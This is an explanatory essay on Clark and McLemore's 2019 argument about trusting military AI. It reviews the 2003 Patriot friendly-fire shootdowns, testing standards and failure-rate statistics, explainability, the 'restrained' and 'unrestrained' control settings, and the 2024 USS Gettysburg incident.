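# "The Devil You Know": Charles Clark and Connor McLemore on trust in military AI

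## The essay and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns it begins with

*The Devil You Know* is a short essay by Charles Clark and Connor McLemore about what it would take for people to trust artificial intelligence in weapon systems. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, published it on 23 September 2019. Clark and McLemore were both lieutenant commanders in the US Navy. Clark flew SH-60 helicopters, and McLemore was a flight officer on the E-2C radar aircraft. By 2019 both were analysts in OPNAV N81, the assessment division of the Navy's headquarters staff, but the essay gives their personal views.

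The essay answers a public call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent federal body. The commission was preparing two reports for Congress, and its leaders wanted to hear from new voices. *In Search of Ideas* (Work and Schmidt, 2019) listed questions for the magazine's readers. Clark and McLemore took question 5(d), on what the government should do so that the public, end users, strategic decision-makers and allies trust AI for national security. They bring up the public's trust three times but never return to allies, although the first two airmen to die in their opening paragraph flew for the Royal Air Force.

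Clark and McLemore based the essay on their chapter for Tangredi and Galdorisi's *AI at War* (2021), a collection by more than thirty contributors that came out a year and a half after the essay. In the chapter, "Practical Applications of Naval AI", they warn that imperfect AI endangers its users as well as their opponents. McLemore had also written for the magazine before. He and Lauzen discussed how the Navy should adapt as the technology matures in *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare* (2018).

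Clark and McLemore argued in 2019 that a military can trust an AI-enabled weapon with narrow, anticipated tasks after thorough design, training and exhaustive testing, but should not trust it with anything else. Trained operators, rather than vendors, should be responsible for certifying what the system can do and under what conditions. Commanders also need words for how much freedom they are giving a machine, so Clark and McLemore propose "restrained" AI for a system slowed enough for people to understand its actions and "unrestrained" AI for one that may act faster than people can follow. When something goes wrong, investigators should trace the failure to people, because software cannot bear moral blame. Clark and McLemore write that completely trustworthy AI combat systems do not exist and perhaps never will, but they expect militaries to field AI anyway for the advantage it gives.

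Clark and McLemore never explain the title, which comes from the proverb "better the devil you know than the devil you don't". They make no sustained comparison between familiar human operators and unfamiliar machines, though a reader could take the title to refer to that contrast. One guess that would suit the argument is that the known devil is a flawed machine whose limits its operators have learned.

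### How Patriot works

The system in the essay's opening paragraph is Patriot, the US Army's main defence against ballistic missiles, in service since 1984. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and missile launchers. Each battery reports to a battalion headquarters, and the Air Force has operational control over the whole force.

The radar detects an object and follows it, which produces a "track". The computer then classifies the track as, for instance, an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It uses the object's flight profile and its response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Failure to answer counts against the target. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience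 of Patriot and similar systems. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that after the computer classifies a track, the crew should add whatever it knows from outside the system, judge whether the target is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow a shot, and decide whether to fire.

A switch sets the Patriot to semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person authorises it, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

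One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran the battle more or less alone, which few would have objected to in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among many friendly aircraft, where a wrong classification is much more likely. Hawley and colleagues found the logic too "brittle" for that setting, meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode at all. Crews used it against Iraq's Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step by hand. By Hawley's account, the Army came out of the war trusting automatic mode far more than was justified.

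### The three incidents

The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, though crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that in 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or over 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

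The first shootdown came at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. (British documents date it 22 March because it was 11.48 p.m. GMT.) An RAF Tornado GR4A, the second of a pair, was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The RAF's Board of Inquiry reconstructed what followed, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary of its findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). On the Patriot crew's screen, the Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried its IFF, got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

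The board listed many contributory factors, several of which neither crew could have seen. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Every coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The classification criteria were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world and were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much more specific to the known Iraqi threat. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have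 reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

Clark and McLemore write that the Army was running its batteries in "automated mode", which lets missiles fire without human interaction. This is hard to reconcile with the British findings on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) quotes the same sentence in *Machine Failing*, where he reviews the Patriot case among several military software accidents. The ministry describes the battery as operating autonomously, by which it means cut off from headquarters. It never names the engagement mode. Hawley's account of the following days implies that the batteries were in automatic. Both versions could be true, since a crew in automatic mode still has to decide whether to stop the shot. Even so, in the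 ministry's account the crew believed a wrong classification and acted on it. How long they had is also uncertain. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an earlier and more technical report, gives them less than ten seconds. Neither he nor the ministry specifies when that time began.

In the second incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot, mistaking the battery for an enemy air defence site, hit it with a missile. No Patriot fired and nobody died. Clark and McLemore date this to the day after the Tornado shootdown and Ding to two days after; the Defense Science Board gives no date. Clark and McLemore say the missile disabled the radar, while Ding says it destroyed the battery. A pilot quoted in one of Ding's notes describes the Patriots as "down one radar", which favours Clark and McLemore's account. The same pilot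 complained that Patriot crews had regularly been locking on to friendly aircraft.

The response to the first incident led to the third. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any battery fired again, and according to Hawley they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not engage anything until somebody brought a launcher back to ready.

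In early April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding says more specifically that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" of missiles. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under the battalion's command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

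Its missile was a PAC-3, a newer interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its own seeker as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile there, and the seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18C over central Iraq. The pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. Clark and McLemore's description of automated fire fits this case much better than it fits the Tornado shootdown, although a person gave the order that released the missile, without realising it would.

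An Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement, because it believed there was enough evidence after launch to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias.

### What the investigators found

Sources differ on the number of incidents. In 2017 Hawley wrote that two out of 11 ballistic missile engagements were fratricides (attacks that kill or shoot down one's own side or allies), which is loosely worded because neither aircraft was a ballistic missile. He was clearer in his 2007 report, where he wrote that US batteries made 11 engagements in all, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. Ding, taking his figures from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements,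 or 25 per cent. His third incident is the F-16, which adds one to both the incidents and the engagements. Hawley's count is the better measure of how often a US Patriot launch was aimed at the wrong target, because no Patriot fired at the F-16.

The Defense Science Board spent almost a year studying Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary of its classified report in January 2005. It rated the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine threatening ballistic missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The board identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns of friendly aircraft. First, the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Second, air defence systems that were supposed to share their data mostly did not, so a battery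 "can be very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted more operator involvement and control. Clark and McLemore include only the third shortfall in their opening.

The summary's figures help explain how a generally reliable system could do this. With 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot might observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill someone.

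The Army held its own inquiry, and in 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory for another review. Vane wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found more trust in the automation than its performance warranted, and crews whose training had consisted of rote drills. The team did not put most of the blame on the crews. Hawley thought they had done what the Army had taught them, and that the causes were decisions made years earlier by designers, trainers and commanders.

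Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already revealed the underlying fault, Patriot's misclassification of tracks. He adds that later software upgrades did not fully correct it and that the information was never included in operator training. Ding, quoting Scharre, reports the same about the specific error behind the Tornado's loss, mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

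### How the shootdowns stopped

Clark and McLemore write that after White's death the batteries switched to manual modes, in which a person has to give the order to fire, and that this "ended fratricide incidents". In Hawley's account, the Air Force instead withdrew the batteries' authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles usually leave too little time for such a request, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

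The two accounts may describe the same orders, since a battery that needs outside approval for every shot is under a kind of manual control, but they support different conclusions. If the batteries never fired again, the lack of further fratricides is no evidence that people at the firing switch would have told friend from enemy any better. Clark and McLemore partly concede this when they add that the change might not have been possible against a stronger Iraqi military. On Hawley's account, even one more missile could have exposed the risk of the change.

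Afterwards, the Army added more oversight to the chain of command for firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. It also wrote new software to address the faults of 2003. In an operational test of that software, which Hawley's team observed, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

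## Trust based on tested performance

Clark and McLemore write that people should be able to trust an AI-enabled weapon that is "comprehensively designed, well-trained, and exhaustively tested" with "some narrow, specific, anticipated tasks with describable and predictable rules". This standard for trust sets conditions on both the weapon and the task. They do not define these terms, but two examples involving aircraft show roughly what they mean.

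Clark and McLemore's example of a task suited to this kind of trust is landing an unmanned Navy aircraft on a carrier. Landing on a ship is difficult and once took highly trained pilots, but a difficult task can still be suitable. The aircraft has one job, and nobody on the ship is trying to interfere with it. Its designers knew the job in advance, and they could describe a correct approach and measure how far the aircraft strayed from it.

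In their bad case, a robotic aircraft that has learned to fly itself across open sky enters congested airspace, where it may risk a collision. The aircraft is the same, and perhaps its order to fly from one base to another is too, but its training did not cover the new surroundings. Tested performance, meaning how well a system did in trials, therefore describes a system doing a particular task in particular conditions.

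Nobody can test an aircraft in every combination of weather, traffic and equipment faults it might meet. Clark and McLemore must mean "exhaustively" in a weaker sense, because they say an accident could result from a design flaw that testers missed, and they concede that completely trustworthy combat AI may never exist. In their view, a commander can rely on a well-tested system for its task and should still expect it to fail sometimes, but they do not say what failure rate would be too high.

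### The 2018 essay on explainability

McLemore and Lauzen used almost identical wording for the task conditions in 2018, but they were describing what an algorithm can learn to do. The 2019 essay uses the conditions to describe what people should trust an algorithm to do.

The earlier essay also deals directly with explainability, the extent to which people can learn why a system produced a particular output. Clark and McLemore never use the word. McLemore and Lauzen wrote that most AI applications relied on techniques that are not easily explained. Consumers accept this, though few know how Uber assigns drivers or how Google ranks its results, and McLemore and Lauzen thought explainability might matter less in commercial products as long as the algorithms worked. They were more cautious about the Navy, where a bad system could quickly do enormous damage. Sailors would not have to be experts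 in the techniques, but they would need a stronger understanding of what AI can and cannot do. McLemore and Lauzen proposed using understandable benchmarks for a "good enough, fast enough" solution when buying AI, so that trust would grow as the system met them.

McLemore and Lauzen judge whether AI is good enough by comparing it with the people who do the job now. Adapting a remark by the statistician George Box, they say that essentially all AI is wrong, but some of it is useful. Useful AI produces acceptable results at least a little faster, better or cheaper than people do. Whether AI can do this depends on the task. They expected it to pair a ship's weapons with a swarm of incoming threats as well as staff do, and orders of magnitude faster. AI had beaten professionals at two-player poker in 2017, but McLemore and Lauzen thought it would fail if the players could invent new rules with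 every hand.

This benchmark is sensible and easier to meet than perfection. But it requires the Navy to run a second testing programme, to measure its own staff under the same conditions as the machine.

McLemore and Lauzen also warn that too much trust in AI will probably harm the Navy more than too little, but they offer no evidence for the comparison. Patriot fits their warning, but in other cases too little trust did the harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

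### The argument behind the standard

Neither essay sets out its reasoning step by step. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. People reasonably rely on tools, and on other people, whose workings they cannot fully explain.
2. Measured performance at a job is evidence of reliability at that job.
3. Testing can supply that evidence for an AI system on a narrow task under stated conditions.
4. So people can reasonably rely on the system for that task, under those conditions, without a full explanation of how it works.

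Wood (2026) reasonably thinks that people can call an opaque military system capable and reliable if it does what it should across a great many test conditions. As *AI, Trust, and Teaming* observes, human beings are opaque too, and nobody inspects a colleague's mind before trusting them.

But officers judge a colleague's record using what they already know about people. They know roughly how tired or frightened people go wrong, and they can ask a colleague what they were thinking. AI fails in less familiar ways. Wood lists programming errors, electronic attack and bad training data, and adds that networked systems can spread a mistake across many combat platforms at once. Good records from ten aircraft running the same software are also much weaker evidence than good records from ten pilots, because the aircraft share any flaws in that software.

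A record also covers only what the testers chose to score. Wood imagines a system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but does not account for nearby civilians. It would do very well in a trial that counted only destroyed vehicles.

### How much a clean record proves

If testers run *n* independent trials, and the system has the same unknown chance *p* of failing in each, the chance that it completes them all without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with zero failures at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/*n*.

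After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. After 3,000, it could be as high as about 0.1 per cent. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the 1 per cent limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on how many chances the system has to fail, and the Patriot batteries in Iraq had millions. To show with the same confidence that a battery would err in fewer than one in a million cases, testers would need about three million trials without an error. They could only run that many in simulation, so the result's reliability would depend on how closely the simulation matched real airspace.

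The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Replaying one approach 300 times on unchanged software may provide little more evidence than running it once. Completing 3,000 flights across open sky without a failure doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate in congested airspace. Good tests also don't help operators who never hear the results, as happened with the Patriot misclassifications that the Army's tests had found before the war.

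### Enemies who change the pattern

In war, the opponent chooses many of the conditions. McLemore and Lauzen give the example of software that has learned to recognise a warship. They advise against relying on it if someone can alter the ship's appearance in ways the designers did not foresee. They would use automated pattern recognition only for patterns that are hard to disrupt.

A failure rate of 1 per cent is an average over the test cases, but an enemy will look for a case that fools the system and use it repeatedly. The system might fail nearly every time against that trick.

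This makes "predictable" a very demanding requirement in the 2019 standard. Clark and McLemore expect AI to assign weapons to targets, allocate radio frequencies and coordinate swarms in combat. McLemore and Lauzen had earlier called such tasks suitable for AI because Navy doctrine already describes their rules in detail. But doctrine describes only the Navy's side. In combat, unlike in a carrier landing, an opponent can read the situation differently, jam the frequencies or send decoys.

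Systems can also get worse without enemy interference. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists "post-deployment drift", a decline in performance over time, and misclassified targets under unfamiliar conditions among the problems of modern military AI. A test result is therefore reliable only for a limited time, a limit Clark and McLemore do not mention.

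### Classifiers and planners

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that the military's usual basis for trust, validating that a system is accurate and robust under its expected conditions, works for some kinds of AI but much less well for others. It works for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles because, even if an operator is unsure of an identification at the time, somebody can in principle check it later, and developers can retrain the model if it was wrong.

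A language model that drafts a plan or guesses at an enemy's intentions is harder to score. The best available plan may still fail, and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. For mysteries, Pfaff would assess how well the whole arrangement of people and machines "fits" its surroundings, meaning whether it picks up the relevant information, produces plausible explanations, and revises them as events unfold.

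The contrast is a little too sharp, because some predictions can be scored. If a model makes a few hundred forecasts at 70 per cent, such as that an enemy unit will move by Friday, analysts can check whether about 70 per cent of them come true. One-off plans are harder to score. "Fit" is also much vaguer than a failure rate, and Pfaff's comparison with predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive, is less reassuring when an error could mean shooting down a friendly aircraft.

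None of this refutes Clark and McLemore, because their standard never covered work without predictable rules. But they have little to offer a commander whose AI writes plans. Writing in 2018, McLemore and Lauzen thought that machines could not learn to think and that such work would stay with people.

Drawing on a book by Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff warns that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a system that hardly ever fails. The warning applies to classifiers too, since a better test record would mean fewer errors but also less careful supervision.

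### What raises soldiers' trust

Pfaff separates trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on the properties of the thing people trust. Experiments on soldiers mostly measure the attitude.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They read about a fictional war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Nine features of the descriptions varied at random, including precision, autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation. Average trust was 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level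 of deaths. Explanation was not among the nine features, so the experiment cannot show whether these officers would have wanted an explanation. It does show that they cared about performance, as Clark and McLemore would hope.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, did test explanations. Researchers rebuilt an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were reluctant to follow the AI, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. "Explainable AI" features reduced this reluctance and, according to the abstract, made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted the abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

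*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, and more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of over-reliance. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, the added detail was three points of source data for each strike scenario. If that is right, participants learned what evidence a recommendation was based on but not how the software had weighed it.

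Closing the gap is good only if the recommendations are sound. If they are not, the same explanation could make a soldier more willing to approve a mistaken strike.

Kahn and colleagues come closest to testing the essay's idea. In May 2025 they asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training under these conditions, while others read that it was still in testing. Cadets switched their answers 8.5 per cent of the time in the first case and 4.6 per cent in the second. Whether the adviser was described as human or AI made no significant difference. In a comparison group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, what participants read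 about the adviser's testing made almost no difference.

The cadets gave more weight to advice from a tested source, as Clark and McLemore recommend. But the "tested" label had no connection with accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing without having seen any results, and a vendor could make the same claim in a brochure.

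On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. They rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent, about the same as the public's 45.1. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these rejections may reflect participants' confidence in their first answer. Still, the result fits poorly with McLemore and Lauzen's warning about too much trust, since too little trust was by far the more common error in this task.

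### What explanations can add

A failure rate gives an operator the odds over many cases, but it does not help much with deciding whether the case on the screen is one of the failures. A reason for the computer's classification could help. In the Tornado case, if the Patriot crew had read next to the words "anti-radiation missile" that the computer was going by a descending flight path and a missing IFF reply, they might have noticed that a friendly aircraft coming in to land with a broken transponder would look the same. They would not have needed to know anything more about how the software worked.

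The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* adds a legal argument. It calls for giving explainability a higher priority in military AI and questions how well the law of armed conflict fits models whose workings neither their users nor their designers understand.

Wood notes that a system with explanations can be as opaque in practice as one without them, since the user has to trust the explanation as well. Wrong or misleading reasons can damage trust more than giving no reasons. They can also create a false sense of security. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Testers would therefore also have to check whether operators make better decisions with the explanations than without them.

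Wood proposes instead that soldiers treat opaque systems as handlers treat military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but has worked with the dog long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood would bring in an AI system's future handlers while developers are still training it, have them try to trick or break it, and keep them involved in repairs and retraining after a deployment. They would learn more about where it fails from this experience than they could from a certificate.

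This would have been an improvement on the rote drills of the Patriot crews. Its weakness is its reliance on the handler's "gut feeling". Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity with an animal does not always make people good at predicting it, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. A software update could also change the system overnight, leaving the handler's trust based on the old version. People also get attached to machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Familiarity can make trust better informed or merely stronger, and only a record of results will show which has happened.

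### US testing rules

American policy already requires much of what Clark and McLemore want. The main document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires realistic testing of the hardware and software of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the weapons must work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. This is stricter than the testing standard in the 2019 essay, which does not include the enemy. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must break off or request operator input.

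According to a Congressional Research Service (2026) briefing for Congress, the directive also requires new tests when a system changes, including when machine learning causes the change. New tests are needed because 3,000 trials of last month's software without a failure are only indirect evidence about this month's. Repeated testing could become expensive for systems that change often. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so officials have to judge how much testing is enough for each weapon.

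The kind of planning software that worries Pfaff doesn't fit well into rules written for weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

The rules are also under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range and standard testing methods for national security, according to *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. If methods differ, two programmes could each report 3,000 trials without a failure, even though one flew in crowded, jammed airspace and the other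 in open sky.

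## Restrained and unrestrained AI: speed against understanding

A weapon that has passed every test may still act too fast for its crew to follow. Clark and McLemore wanted commanders to have words for deciding when to allow this. They call AI "restrained" when people have intentionally slowed it so that they can understand it, and "unrestrained" when it is allowed to act too fast for that. The terms describe a setting, so the same ship's gun could switch from restrained to unrestrained within hours.

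Clark and McLemore give the example of a commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The ships have point defences, which are short-range guns and missiles that protect a ship from nearby threats. In a crisis, the commander could quickly order the group to unrestrain these defences, accepting a higher risk of friendly fire in return for speed. If tensions eased, the commander could restrain them again.

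### The trade-off

An invented example shows why a commander might want to do this. Suppose a ship detects a volley of cruise missiles 90 seconds before they hit, and its crew, working through them one at a time, needs 20 seconds to check each and approve a shot. The crew has time to approve only four shots before the missiles hit, and this ignores the time the ship's own missiles need to reach their targets. An unrestrained system could assign a shot to every missile within a second or two.

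The same speed makes mistakes worse, because the system could fire at several friendly aircraft before anyone noticed the first error. Which risk is greater depends on what is in the sky. Iraq in 2003 was a very bad setting for unrestrained fire, because there were few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Unrestrained fire suits a ship facing twenty missiles with no friendly aircraft nearby much better. Clark and McLemore give no rule for when to switch to it, but a commander could reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft by sending them away first.

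But the defences need to be restrained by the time the aircraft return. The RAF Tornado shot down in 2003 and the US Navy jet that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024 were both coming in to land.

McLemore returned to the subject at a Naval War College conference in October 2019, a month after the essay. Steele (2019) reports in *U.S. Naval War College Conference on Artificial Intelligence* that McLemore thought a person who understands the system would probably have to stay "in the loop" for accountability. But he also warned that slowing or simplifying a system to make it understandable could give the opponent an advantage. He suggested that unrestrained AI might be the better choice when "things are going south, and the humans have lost situational awareness".

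In the essay, the commander unrestrains the defences because the enemy is fast. At the conference, McLemore went further and was also willing to do so because the people were confused, which is when they are least able to tell whether the machine is right.

### Existing terms for control

Clark and McLemore propose a vocabulary and write that "No such language currently exists." This is too strong, because militaries already had several ways to describe how much a weapon may do by itself.

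Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes determine whether the system needs a person's permission to fire, not whether the person has time to think. A crew in automatic mode might have a minute to consider a slow aircraft but almost no time to consider a ballistic missile.

Engineers also distinguish between a person "in the loop" and "on the loop". By Hawley's definitions, people in the loop keep certain key functions and make all or most of the decisions. People on the loop set goals for a system that otherwise runs automatically, watch it, and intervene when necessary. A person who is nominally on the loop may be unable to intervene if the system is too fast to follow. The essay's terms are most useful here because they identify when supervision can work.

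Weapons control orders set what a unit may shoot at. In US doctrine, "weapons free" allows a unit to fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" allows it to fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" allows it to fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, lists weapons control status among the things the commander of an area's air defences sets for all subordinates. A carrier group commander could therefore already loosen or tighten the group's defences with a brief order. But these orders govern identification, not speed. A system could be unrestrained and under "weapons tight" at once, firing very fast but only at tracks it had classified as hostile.

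The closest match, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, was already seven years old. It defined a category of "human-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage. It allowed their use to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, which is almost the same as the carrier example. The directive had no short spoken order for switching between settings, and no name for a weapon that has become too fast to supervise. Clark and McLemore could fairly have claimed to fill those two gaps.

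The Pentagon didn't adopt Clark and McLemore's terms when it rewrote the directive in 2023. It kept the older scheme, with "operator-supervised" in place of "human-supervised". A reviewer of *AI at War* for The Naval Review (2021), a British professional journal, did take up the idea of restraint. The reviewer wrote that a country's "moral libertarianism" would largely decide whether it used "unrestrained" AI, and worried that Western countries had not fully considered how their restraints would disadvantage them in a war. The reviewer doesn't say which chapter prompted this, and treats restraint as a national policy, whereas "The Devil You Know" treats it as a setting that one commander might change twice in a day.

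### Whether slowing a system makes it understandable

Restraint works as Clark and McLemore intend only if people can understand a system once it slows down. A gun that fires at anything approaching a ship above a certain speed acts too quickly for the crew to follow, but its rule is simple enough that they could easily understand it from a slow-motion replay. But if nobody can tell why image-recognition software labelled a truck as a missile launcher, making the software take an hour over each picture would not make it any easier to understand.

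Clark and McLemore partly recognise this. They write that the actions of AI weapons will be "too fast and complicated" for people to understand as they happen. They mention "slowing or simplifying" as ways to exert control, but their definition of restrained AI includes only slowing.

Extra time can still help with an opaque system, because the crew can check its answer without knowing how the system reached it. They can call the aircraft by radio, ask another ship what it sees, or wait to see whether the track turns. This helps less than understanding the system would, and it depends on the crew making the checks.

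### A restraint lifted by mistake

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders in Iraq partially restrained the Patriot launchers by putting them on standby, so that someone had to take one more step before any could fire. The tactical director mistakenly removed that restraint by ordering the launchers brought to "ready", and Nathan White died. Hawley calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage".

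The case is better evidence for a new vocabulary than anything Clark and McLemore offer, though they mention only the shootdown and not the order. "Ready" sounds like preparation, and if procedure had required the director to say "unrestrain" instead, he might have realised he was letting the batteries fire.

Clearer wording might not have prevented the shot, because the director had not accounted for automatic mode and so did not foresee what the order would set off. The system was also reporting an incoming ballistic missile, so the director might have given the order even with a full understanding of its effect. Standby delayed the shot but gave no one a better way to find out that the missile did not exist.

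### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The cruiser uses Aegis, a highly automated system that combines radar, computers and missiles. On the evening of 21 December the group launched its first strike on the Houthis, the rebel movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected.

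Late that night the last aircraft were still returning to the carrier, but watchstanders on the cruiser Gettysburg believed all of them had landed, according to Marine Corps Times, which draws on the Navy's investigation. Two F/A-18F Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

In Shukla's timeline, the cruiser detected the two tracks at 11.23 p.m. GMT. The captain, the tactical action officer and the anti-aircraft warfare commander were involved in what followed. A minute later the crew announced by radio that they were engaging and fired an SM-2 missile, believing they were acting in self-defence. Marine Corps Times puts the shots a minute or so later than Shukla does. The two airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. About 40 seconds after the first launch, Gettysburg fired at the second jet, and the missile passed one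 or two plane lengths behind it, as TWZ reports in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, went almost five minutes without giving an order to hold or cease fire.

The Navy's investigation, released on 4 December 2025, leaves little doubt that people made the firing decisions. Investigators judged the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025), and none of the published accounts mentions automatic fire. The investigators also concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. According to Task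 & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

Manual control, then, does not prevent fratricide by itself. This undercuts the lesson in Clark and McLemore's opening paragraph, where the shootdowns end once a person has to give the order to fire. Aegis would not necessarily have done better alone, because the crew acted on a false picture that came partly from its equipment.

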